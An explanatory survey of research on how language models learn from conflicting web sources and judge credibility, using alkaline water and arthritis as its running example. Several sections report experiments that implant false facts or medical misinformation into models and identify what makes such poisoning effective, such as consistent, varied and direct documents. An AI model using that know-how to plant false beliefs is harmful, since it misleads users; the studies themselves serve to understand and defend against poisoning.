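A user's question normally arrives without a source label, so the model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). A program generated strings of symbols by applying grammar rules at five levels. Each level had two alternative sets of rules, giving 32 possible grammars. Labels identified which set the program had used at some or all of the levels, and half of the training strings had no labels.

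The researchers then gave the trained models the beginning of a string, without labels, and counted how often they completed it grammatically.

| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels performed very badly on short prompts. On longer prompts, the labelled models usually did as well as or slightly better than those trained without labels. All four models had almost the same average prediction loss, and their confidence matched their accuracy almost equally well, so neither measure would have revealed the failure on short prompts.

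The explanation starts from a standard rule of probability, here written for web sources:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, source) · p(source | prompt)

Without a source label, the probability of a continuation is a sum over all possible sources. Each term multiplies the probability that a source would write the continuation by the probability that the prompt came from that source. Training with labels helps a model learn the first factor, but it gives the model less practice at the second, because the labels reveal the source that the model would otherwise have to infer from the text. That inference is easy only when the prompt is long.

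Suppose a user asks whether alkaline water cures arthritis, and the model rejects the claim 95% of the time when it writes like a hospital page and 10% of the time when it writes like a supplement shop. If the question makes the two styles equally likely, the model rejects the claim 52.5% of the time. If the wording makes the hospital style 90% likely, it does so 86.5% of the time.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the same equation to argue that whoever writes the prompt controls which source the model infers, since a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make it write like Reddit. It proposes giving the model source information through a separate channel that the prompt text cannot change.

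The danger may be smaller for real models than the grammar result suggests. English text contains more clues than five symbols from an invented language, and MeCo trains the model without labels in its final stretch. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, web addresses brought almost no benefit without worked examples, but they did no harm. Chatbots also go through fine-tuning, which none of these studies included.

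### Efficiency and credibility

None of these pretraining studies compared how much a model relies on each source with how reliable that source is. The closest evidence is MeCo's result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where source labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. But ordinary training on more text or on more strictly selected text each reached 37.8%. With at most 1,000 questions, a three-point difference could also be partly due to chance.

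Gao and colleagues also added labels to the test questions. On common-sense questions, their model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no label and 53.6% with 4chan's address. The model had evidently learned to connect addresses with different kinds of text. But in their other tests, even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, helped. The operator of a pseudoscience site could register a similar name, and a model might treat the site's pages as educational.

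A respectable label doesn't guarantee truth. For *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the researchers strengthened a label's effect by comparing the model's scores for each possible next token with and without it:

score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

A value of γ above 1 exaggerates the label's influence. Given the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and X-rays, although researchers discovered insulin in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. Given a label for fashion blogs and γ at 2, it generated the claim that assassins killed Julius Caesar because "of his taste in makeup". The labels changed the subject and style of the text, and the model generated false claims to match.

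The quality scores in these experiments are the FineWeb-Edu classifier's grades for educational value. *Beyond URLs* reports that models trained with web addresses represented these grades more clearly in their internal activity, but this is not evidence about accuracy. *MAPLE* (2026) describes pretraining on news articles with and without labels for web address, country and continent. It tests whether a model gives answers suited to a particular region, not whether the model favours accurate newspapers.

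Two studies tested reliability directly, but in fine-tuning. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases. A training statement might be that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and separate training questions were about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

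In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, all true, without any questions. When they later asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the statement had carried the reliable tag, which means it had learned to absorb more from a source that had been right before. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it first appeared in models with about a billion parameters.

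When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit the other results, and the researchers couldn't explain it.

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar test in which two news sources gave conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots. Other training examples agreed more often with one source, and the fine-tuned model learned to give that source's answers.

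Both studies are evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to treat sources differently according to how reliable they have been. But they used small artificial settings in which other training examples showed which source was right. For an obscure remedy, the web may contain no such examples. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags less dependable, the difference in what the model learned from each tag also shrank, so the effect would probably be weaker for sites that mix sound articles with false ones.

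Source labels could also mislead a model when a site gets a new owner. For example, a model that had learned to rely on *Space Daily*'s old journalism might absorb the new owner's filler more readily because the filler carries the same label.

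## Which claim a model learns when pages disagree

When web pages contradict each other, training pushes a model towards the claim that appears more often, unless something else in the text helps to predict which claim comes next. Style, a source's record of agreeing with other text, and the kind of author can all help predict this, and each has changed what models learned in small experiments. But these cues favour the truth only where they correlate with it, so a model may learn a false theory that many pages state fluently and consistently.

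The loss explains why frequency matters. Suppose a share q of the pages on some question give the false answer, the rest give the true one, and nothing earlier on a page indicates which is coming. If the model gives the false answer a probability p, its average loss on the answer is

loss = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

A model's average loss is lowest when the probability it gives the false answer equals the share of pages that state it. With ten false pages and two true ones, that probability is 10/12, or 83%, and the loss is 0.45. A model that gave the false answer a probability of only 1% would have a loss of 3.84, and training would push the probability back towards 83%.

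In practice, earlier text on the page usually indicates which answer will follow. A shop's page, for example, has often mentioned prices or customers before it mentions arthritis. A capable model can then predict the false answer on sales pages and the true one on hospital pages, which brings its loss below 0.45, and it ends up storing both. A user's question looks like neither kind of page, so the loss alone doesn't determine which answer the user gets.

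### Frequency

The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models answer a factual question better if their pretraining corpus has more documents related to it, and worse if researchers remove those documents. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) extends the idea to facts that change over time. If a corpus contains several answers to a question, a model should spread its probability over them.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with between 500 million and seven billion parameters, on statements about 52 general-knowledge questions, such as which animal runs fastest. The statements ranged in style from social media posts to academic prose, and the researchers varied the share that was false.

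| False share of training statements | False answers afterwards | Estimated false share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The last column assumes that 30% of answers matched neither version, since the actual figure was typically 25% to 35%. On that assumption, the answers that did match one follow the training text fairly closely. The preferred answer often held steady for a long stretch and then flipped. When every statement was false, the answers shifted visibly after only about 100,000 tokens. But the extra training contained only these statements, so it was far more concentrated than any web corpus.

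Counting pages also leaves out what the model has already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 false facts, using machine-written documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model typically learned a false fact after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. The probability the model assigned to the false version before fine-tuning predicted the result fairly well (r² was near 0.6 on most tests).

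False technical claims that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, usually persisted when a second model argued against them. Claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, persisted less often. The claim that alkaline water cures arthritis is probably closer to the first kind.

It is also unclear what should count as a repetition. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how much they differed. Variety made little difference when models were asked directly about the false fact, but models trained on varied documents used the fact much more in tasks that only indirectly involved it. Forty separate articles on a content farm about dosage, diet and personal recovery may therefore do more to teach a model to reason from a claim than one article reworded forty times, though both may teach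 it to repeat the claim.

### Style

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style can decide between two claims that are equally common. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five short biographies in one style contained the first set, and five in another style contained the second. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on all of them, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to plain statements of the two versions. These are the shares of comparisons that the first style won, where 50% means no preference:

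| Comparison | First style wins |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The averages combine very different results. Newspaper style beat novel style in 80.1% of comparisons for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. When the test statements were in novel style, the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the test. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia models, and it also appeared in two Chinese models.

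Li and colleagues suspected that the preference came from agreement with other text, because newspapers tend to agree with the rest of a corpus more than novels do. To test this, they began biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some of the people described, other biographies in a neutral style agreed with one group's version more often than the other's. For the rest, the model saw only the two conflicting versions.

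The model showed no preference when both groups had equal backing, but when one group had more, it favoured that group even for people without any additional biographies. It also learned a subtler cue when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

The same method removed the original preference for newspaper style over novel style when other text supported claims in the two styles equally, and reversed it when other text favored the novel-style claims nine to one. In these experiments, then, style mattered because it had indicated which claims other text supported. Style can be a poor guide to claims about a fashionable remedy, because the other text may be mostly sales pages.

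All of these experiments fine-tuned models on artificial biographies, in which no version was more plausible than another. Each version also appeared in the same number of biographies, so the experiments didn't test how many extra copies a better style can outweigh.

In their study of false facts, Slocum and colleagues found much less effect from signs of authority. They rewrote the fine-tuning documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model absorbed the false fact about equally well each time. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests. The model learned the false fact best when the documents agreed with each other and stated it directly. Leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]" did little harm, so a content farm's sloppiness may not keep its claims out of a model. The two studies are compatible if style matters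 mainly when conflicting claims have about equal support, because Slocum and colleagues' documents about each false fact all supported it.

### Learned reliability

The tag experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues generalize this idea. A model learned more from definitions carrying a random tag that had previously marked correct definitions. The newspaper names used by Li and colleagues worked in much the same way, and a writing style could too.

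When the "reliable" tag was right only half the time, the model treated both tags alike. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on the other evidence, and absorbed wrong definitions tagged reliable more than correct definitions tagged unreliable. A model could therefore learn the occasional false article on a very accurate site more readily than the true articles on an inaccurate one.

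One possible mechanism is gradient similarity. A training example's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would reduce the loss on that example. If a definition and the questions about it have similar gradients, learning the definition also improves the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that this similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The cause of the similarity is less clear. The effect weakened when they used larger batches of examples for each update, as one theory predicts, but the model's general performance also fell.

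The model doesn't seem to look up the source when it answers. In the standard version of the experiment, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity during a question could not identify which tag the definition had carried. The difference probably arose when the model stored the definition. If the same is true of web text, a model may repeat a shop's claim without any trace of its source. But when the definition gave the alias before the tag, the classifier could identify the tag, so the result may depend on the wording.

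The main effect also depended on word order. It appeared when the famous person's name came last, as in "xyz Cleopatra", but disappeared in most other arrangements. Web pages don't follow a fixed pattern, and their signs of reliability are much less consistent than a tag.

### Personas

A model could also group authors. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) point out that no author is right about everything. To acquire a general notion of truthfulness, a model must connect authors who are right about different things, which it can do if they share features such as a formal style or common beliefs. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a persona. Given a question, the model would infer which persona is likely to answer it and continue the text as that persona would.

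Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on correct answers to questions about popular misconceptions, then tested it on other misconceptions about unrelated subjects. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automatic judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to the researchers' own reading. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the automatic score to 9.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

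Knowing that blood type doesn't determine personality doesn't help a model answer a question about the climate, so the fine-tuning must have changed something more general. It may have been a truthful persona or something cruder, such as a tendency to answer "no". Joshi and colleagues point out that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

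Their second experiment used invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with its author's name. They trained a small model on equations from seven authors, four of whom never used the fourth operator. They then tested how the model would complete an equation that used this operator and began with one of those four authors' names.

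If the other three authors were each consistently truthful or consistently untruthful, the model extended the pattern to new authors. It gave the true result for one who had been right about the first three operators, and the false result for one who had been wrong about them. If each of the three was right about some operators and wrong about others, the model gave false results even for the most truthful new author, because the most similar known author was wrong about the fourth operator.

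The model had also computed both the true and the false result. Simple classifiers applied to its internal activity just before the answer could recover the true result for over 91% of equations and the false one for 79% to 96%, whoever the author was. This fits the idea that a model stores contradictory claims and selects one according to context.

The breakdown is the more relevant result for pseudoscience. A supplement shop's blog may be right about vitamins, sleep and exercise but wrong about alkaline water, so its author doesn't fit neatly into a truthful or an untruthful group. Real text also seldom identifies its author as clearly as these equations did. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features a model uses to group authors could be superficial.

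### Scattered errors and consistent theories

Which claim a model learns may depend on the structure of the false claims, as well as on how often each claim appears and who seems to be making it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on worked mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

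The obvious way to measure a preference is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This can mislead. Take a problem with 12 possible errors and a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies of random errors. It gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 4%, so the correct one wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for correctness. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce:

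share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The corpus contained one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, so a model that only reproduces frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the time, regardless of how many different errors are possible.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
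| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The three largest models had a newer design and a different corpus, so only comparisons within each row are reliable. In models with 86 million parameters or more, correct solutions had a modest advantage over random errors but no advantage over a consistent false rule. The low figures for the smallest models are partly an artefact, since a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any false rule still gave about a third of the probability to wrong solutions on a related test.

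Being outnumbered hurt the correct answers less when the errors were random than when they followed a consistent false rule. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answers' share would be 20% in a model that matched training frequencies, but it was 36.1% in the 86-million-parameter models. The models usually favored the consistent false rule when it was in the majority. They gave it the higher probability on 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed it, and on 90% when 80% did.

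Krestnikov had originally explained the results by compression. A consistent false rule is short and needs learning only once, whereas each random error needs storing separately, so training should favour truth over errors that are hard to compress. Three claims from the first version of the paper did not survive the better measure, and Krestnikov withdrew them:

- **More complex false rules are easier to reject.** Rules that required a model to store more constants seemed to lose by more, with the correct solution's share against the one wrong solution in the corpus rising from 55.6% to 71.8%. When Krestnikov counted every possible wrong solution, the share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models hadn't learned the complicated rules and had spread their probability over many wrong answers.
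- **Models prefer a consistent falsehood to the truth.** The shares just below 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability.
- **The preference for truth appears at every size.** On the main corpus it appeared only at 86 million parameters.

A later experiment by Krestnikov suggests that the predictability of errors matters. A digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus contained. When the model could learn this connection, the correct share was 43% to 45%, compared with 54% to 57% for random errors, at every size from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer still had a higher probability than the particular wrong one in the corpus. The lower share might also mean that the models were less sure of their arithmetic, and the saved data can't distinguish the two explanations.

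In one exception to the main finding, a single false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution lost to the truth, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Consistency therefore can't be the only property that decides the outcome, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

### Why this matters for pseudoscience

Pseudoscience often resembles the consistent false rule. Homeopaths believe that a substance that causes a symptom can also cure it, and that diluting the substance makes it stronger. Anyone who knows these two principles can predict that homeopaths will recommend highly diluted coffee for sleeplessness. A model can learn the principles from a few hundred pages and use them to predict thousands more. Mistakes in a carelessly automated content farm, such as wrong dates or invented prices, are closer to random errors. If the mathematical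 results carry over to these pages, a model would partly discount the farm's mistakes but not the homeopaths' theory.

Experiments on small mathematical models can't settle whether their results carry over to large language models, because nothing outside a problem in Krestnikov's corpora contradicted the false rule. The theory that alkaline water cures arthritis conflicts with a great deal of other text, including every page about how strongly acidic the stomach is, and a large model might learn those connections. The gravity claim was fragile in Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that conflict with well-established knowledge does help a model reject a false claim. But the concrete claim succeeded, which suggests that the conflict helps only when it is conspicuous.

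The corpora also had no authors, styles or differences in reputation, so they lacked the cues in the other explanations. The share formula needs a complete list of possible errors, which ordinary prose doesn't have. When Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs with a single replaceable name, there were about 2,800 possible false versions, and even a model trained only on the true paragraphs gave the correct version a 5.6% share. A simpler test on Wikipedia did agree with the mathematical result. Models showed no preference for the true paragraphs when half the text had every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

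### A page that mixes truth and falsehood

True and false text also appear together, most closely on pages that quote a myth to rebut it. If such a page begins "Alkaline water cures arthritis, according to many websites", the model trains on the myth before any sign of doubt. If it instead begins "It is a myth that", the model can learn to predict the claim only after such a warning. The second wording should be safer, though this is an inference from how training works, not a measured result.

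Models don't always learn much from a negation. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not". The model did better with the "is" statements when asked directly who an alias referred to, but not when asked about details, such as the country where the person had lived. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on ordinary narrative text mostly learn which words appear together, which could explain this result. A page rebutting a claim about alkaline water and arthritis also uses both terms together, so it may teach a model the same association as the claim itself.

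One study of real misinformation found more encouraging results. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely reported that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Legal action had been taken against 183 people, but police had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions of them or neutral text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. The arson claim appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, three of 36 after the corrected posts and one of 36 after neutral text. This is only partial evidence about debunking, because a corrected post may repeat the myth less prominently than a debunking article does.

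A page can also combine a true figure with a false interpretation. Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that gave the correct number of people, 24, but described them as arrested for arson instead of charged. Models trained on these passages repeated the arrest claim in 58.3% of answers, while models trained on passages with the correct wording and an inflated number never did. Checking only the numbers would have missed the error in the first set of passages. An article that accurately reports the pH of alkaline water but claims the water cures arthritis might likewise teach a model the false part as easily as the true one.

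Some developers could label falsehoods in their training text. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that 5% to 10% of fine-tuning text consist of fact-checked false claims, each explicitly labeled and corrected. Someone must first identify the false claims, which is feasible for a small fine-tuning set but not for a web crawl. A label for a whole web page would also cover its comment section, where outsiders can plant claims, as Graf and colleagues showed.

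The correction may come much later, in a newer crawl. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then on the true ones. In a version of the experiment where the false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models gave the true capital the higher probability in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. They also played a game where a fixed rule used their yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards. The rule chose the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4% for models that received the same correction but had never seen the false capitals.

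The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually do on the web, with game accuracy at 82.7% after the correction. Still, asking a model directly about alkaline water may not be enough to show that a later correction has worked.

### Unrelated pages in one training sequence

Pages can also end up together by accident. Models train on sequences of a fixed length, often several thousand tokens, and most pages are shorter, so a program packs several documents into each sequence with a marker between them. In the simplest method, the model predicts each token from everything earlier in the sequence, so its predictions on a hospital page might draw on a supplement shop's page and a piece of computer code that came before it. The training program can instead block the model from using other documents. *Regret Pre-training* (2026) describes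 doing this with a mask that sets the attention score between tokens from different documents to minus infinity, which removes their influence on each other.

In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared these methods by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and then having them answer factual questions from memory.

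| Packing method | Correct answers, 2,048-token sequences | Correct answers, 8,192-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents, no mask | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Similar documents together, no mask | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| Mask between documents | 11.6% | 11.0% |

Unrelated text evidently distracted the models, more so in longer sequences, which contain more of it. The mask slowed training by about 4%. Other teams have found similar benefits. *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean model, reports an average test score of 44.48% with a mask and 43.38% without. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that a mask helps when documents are unrelated, but that a model does better without one when the documents are related and training repeats them.

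These experiments measured distraction and did not compare credible with non-credible neighbours. With a mask, it shouldn't matter which pages share a sequence. Without one, random packing would rarely put two pages about alkaline water together, because there are so many other subjects. But Zhao and colleagues matched documents by shared words, so their method might well place a sales page next to a page that refutes it. The model could then learn to tell the two apart, or to continue an accurate page with a sales pitch. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) found that models able to use neighbouring documents needed more documents before their training settled, so the neighbours affect what a model learns.

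### The same style for truth and falsehood

A cue guides a model only if it separates reliable pages from unreliable ones across the whole corpus. In the experiments, newspaper style, tags and groups of authors all stopped guiding the model once they no longer separated the two.

In an unfiltered crawl, badly written pages may be wrong more often than well-written ones, which would make style a weak but useful guide to which claim is true. A quality filter that removes the badly written pages would make style a less useful guide, and rewriting every page in one clean style would weaken it further. This could partly offset the gain from removing junk, though nobody seems to have measured the effect, and filtering has other benefits.

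### Ten sales pages and two medical pages

If a corpus contained ten fluent sales pages claiming that alkaline water cures arthritis by flushing out toxins, and two medical pages stating that it has no effect, the explanations would predict different answers to a user's question.

| Explanation | Prediction | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The false claim has a probability of about 83% | Removing duplicates |
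| Style | The false claim wins if the sales pages read like newspaper articles | Chatty or misspelt sales pages |
| Learned reliability | The false claim wins unless one medical page counts for more than five sales pages | A strong record of medical pages agreeing with other text |
| Personas | The answer depends on how the user asks | A clearer or vaguer hint about who would be answering |
| Consistency | The shared toxin theory gets no discount | Ten sales pages with ten different theories |

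If the ten sales pages are near copies of each other, deduplication leaves only one, and the share of pages making the false claim falls from 83% to 33%. The medical pages gain little from their style, because newspaper and scientific styles were almost exactly tied in the biography experiment. If the persona explanation is right, a model should give the medical answer more often when asked "What do rheumatologists think of alkaline water?" than when asked "Which alkaline water is best for sore joints?"

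If each sales page proposed a different mechanism, each mechanism would have a probability of about 8%, while "it has no effect" would have 17%. A model that always gives its most probable answer would be right, although false answers would still have 83% of the probability in total. The model is more likely to answer with the toxin theory because all ten pages agree on it.

Twelve pages are very few, however. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant most false facts, even in concentrated fine-tuning. A real model's answer would probably depend more on what it had learned elsewhere about water, digestion and arthritis, including from thousands of pages on other miracle cures and their rebuttals. To find out which explanation matters most, researchers could add invented remedies to a pretraining corpus, always with five false pages for each true one. They would vary,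 from remedy to remedy, whether the false pages were fluent or clumsy and whether they shared a theory or contradicted each other. Asking about each remedy in both a doctor's and a shopper's words would also test the persona explanation.

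## How well trained models judge sources

A model is well calibrated about sources when it trusts each one about as much as that source's reliability warrants. When researchers ask trained models to rate well-known news sites, the models usually rank them in roughly the right order. But when pages in a prompt contradict each other, a model can still take its answer from an unreliable source, for instance because that source's page closely matches the question or appears twice.

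### Ranking and confidence

Trust has to be a number before anyone can compare it with a rating. A model's stated trust in a site is the score it gives when someone asks how credible the site is. Its revealed trust is how often its answers follow the site when another source contradicts it. Here are five invented sites, with the share of their claims that are right and the stated trust of two invented models:

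| Site | Claims that are right | Model A's trust | Model B's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital | 95% | 99% | 85% |
| City newspaper | 85% | 97% | 90% |
| Patients' forum | 70% | 95% | 55% |
| Lifestyle content farm | 50% | 92% | 65% |
| Supplement shop | 20% | 90% | 25% |

The usual measure of ranking is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of sites and d is the difference between a site's two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Model A has every site in the right place, so its ρ is 1. Model B swaps the hospital with the newspaper and the forum with the content farm. Four sites are one place off, which gives a ρ of 0.8.

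A model can rank sources well and still trust them too much or too little. Model A ranks sources better than model B, but its average gap between trust and accuracy is 30.6 points, compared with 10 points for model B.

If model A's answers follow its ratings, it gives the hospital's answer whenever the hospital and the shop disagree. But if the shop is the only site with a page about a new remedy, model A assigns 90% confidence to the shop's claims, although only 20% of them are right. A good ranking is enough to settle a conflict between two sources, but it doesn't help when no other source contradicts the first, which is common for obscure remedies.

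Most studies measure only how well models rank sites, because rating agencies grade sites on their own scales. A site with a score of 0.6 isn't necessarily right 60% of the time.

A model that rates sites accurately can still give wrong answers. It might rate a hospital's site above a shop's, yet fail to recognise that alkaline water doesn't cure arthritis. Even a model that recognises this might repeat the shop's claim of a cure when the shop's page is in the prompt. Naming a reliable outlet, recognising a false claim and discounting a weak source in the prompt are therefore separate abilities, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

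### Naming reliable outlets

The simplest test is to give a model a site's address and ask for a credibility score. Yang and Menczer (2023) did this for 7,523 news sites in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. The current version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, most of them from 2024. They prompted each model for a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. They compared the scores with expert ratings from the same combined set that CrediBench uses.

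All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. On these, the average correlation was 0.50 between a model and the experts and 0.79 between two models. As a rough guide, a model and the experts would put two randomly chosen sites in the same order about two times in three, and two models would do so about four times in five. Yang and Menczer suspect that overlapping training text makes the models agree more with each other than with the experts.

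Among models from the same company, larger ones more often declined to rate a site, especially an unpopular one, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A supplement shop's blog is far more obscure than either organisation, so a model that rates it by name may well be guessing.

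Larger models' ratings were no closer to the experts'. The older GPT-3.5 also had a correlation of 0.50. When Kondrup and colleagues gave the more recent GPT-5-mini only the names of sites, it did hardly better than a constant guess, though they measured the size of its errors instead of how well it ranked the sites. The two studies used different samples, and neither tested the strongest models of 2026.

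Models judge sources better when they can read text from the site. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the text of 2,302 homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly called a third of those unreliable. They had the most trouble with outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gives medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash split them almost evenly between reliable and unreliable.

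Loru and colleagues also asked the models which words on the homepage had mattered most. For unreliable sites, "natural cures" was among the five most frequent answers from two of the models, which is encouraging for detecting pseudoscience. But when the models gave reasons for calling a site reliable, "neutral tone" and "neutral language" were among the most common. A content farm can easily produce a neutral tone, so this test may have the same weakness as the filters that measure how a page is written. The words are also the models' own explanations, which may not describe how they reached their answers.

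Both studies found political bias. Seven of the nine models that Yang and Menczer tested rated left-leaning outlets significantly higher than experts did. In the homepage test, all three models misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than they did reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, compares three models' ratings of 47 outlets with expert ratings and with surveys of different political camps.

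An outlet's name can have a very large effect on how credible a model judges it to be. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed image-reading models screenshots of six neutral articles, changing only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" (counting only "yes" and "no") was 99.8% for the *New York Times* and 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The order of the eight outlets closely matched MBFC's ratings (ρ = 0.88), although with so few outlets the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.

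The *Daily Mail* got 81%, higher than the *Daily Mirror*, even though MBFC gives the *Mail* a low rating and ranks the *Mirror* above it. Liao and Cao found that the size of the scores depended on the wording of the question, so these percentages don't measure confidence well. The order of the scores was more stable.

### Recognising false claims

The best-known early test of this ability is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 2021, each with a tempting wrong answer based on a popular misconception. At first, larger models did worse on it than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the misconceptions better. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pretraining but much better after fine-tuning. The questions and answers have been public for five years, so newer models have probably trained on some of them.

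Researchers now use the questions in other ways. In *ConflictScore* (2026), for example, a model reads documents from a web search before choosing between two answers, which tests how it handles the documents as well as what it remembers.

Political claims are harder for models to judge than popular myths. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of 15 models and more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received. This is demanding because a model could identify a claim as misleading and still choose the wrong degree. Models did better when given curated evidence, which suggests that part of the difficulty is finding good sources, not just reasoning about them.

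A model may repeat a medical falsehood even when it can identify it as false. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. A request might treat the two names as different drugs and ask the model to write advice to take one instead of the other. The models did not reliably refuse, even when they had the knowledge to identify the mistake. A high score on a medical exam therefore doesn't show that a model will reject a user's false premise about alkaline water.

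Medical benchmarks can also miss damage from false training text. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues trained models on a pretraining corpus after replacing a small part of it with medical misinformation. Replacing about one token in 100,000 was enough to make the models produce more harmful medical statements. The models still scored about as well on standard medical benchmarks as those trained on the original text.

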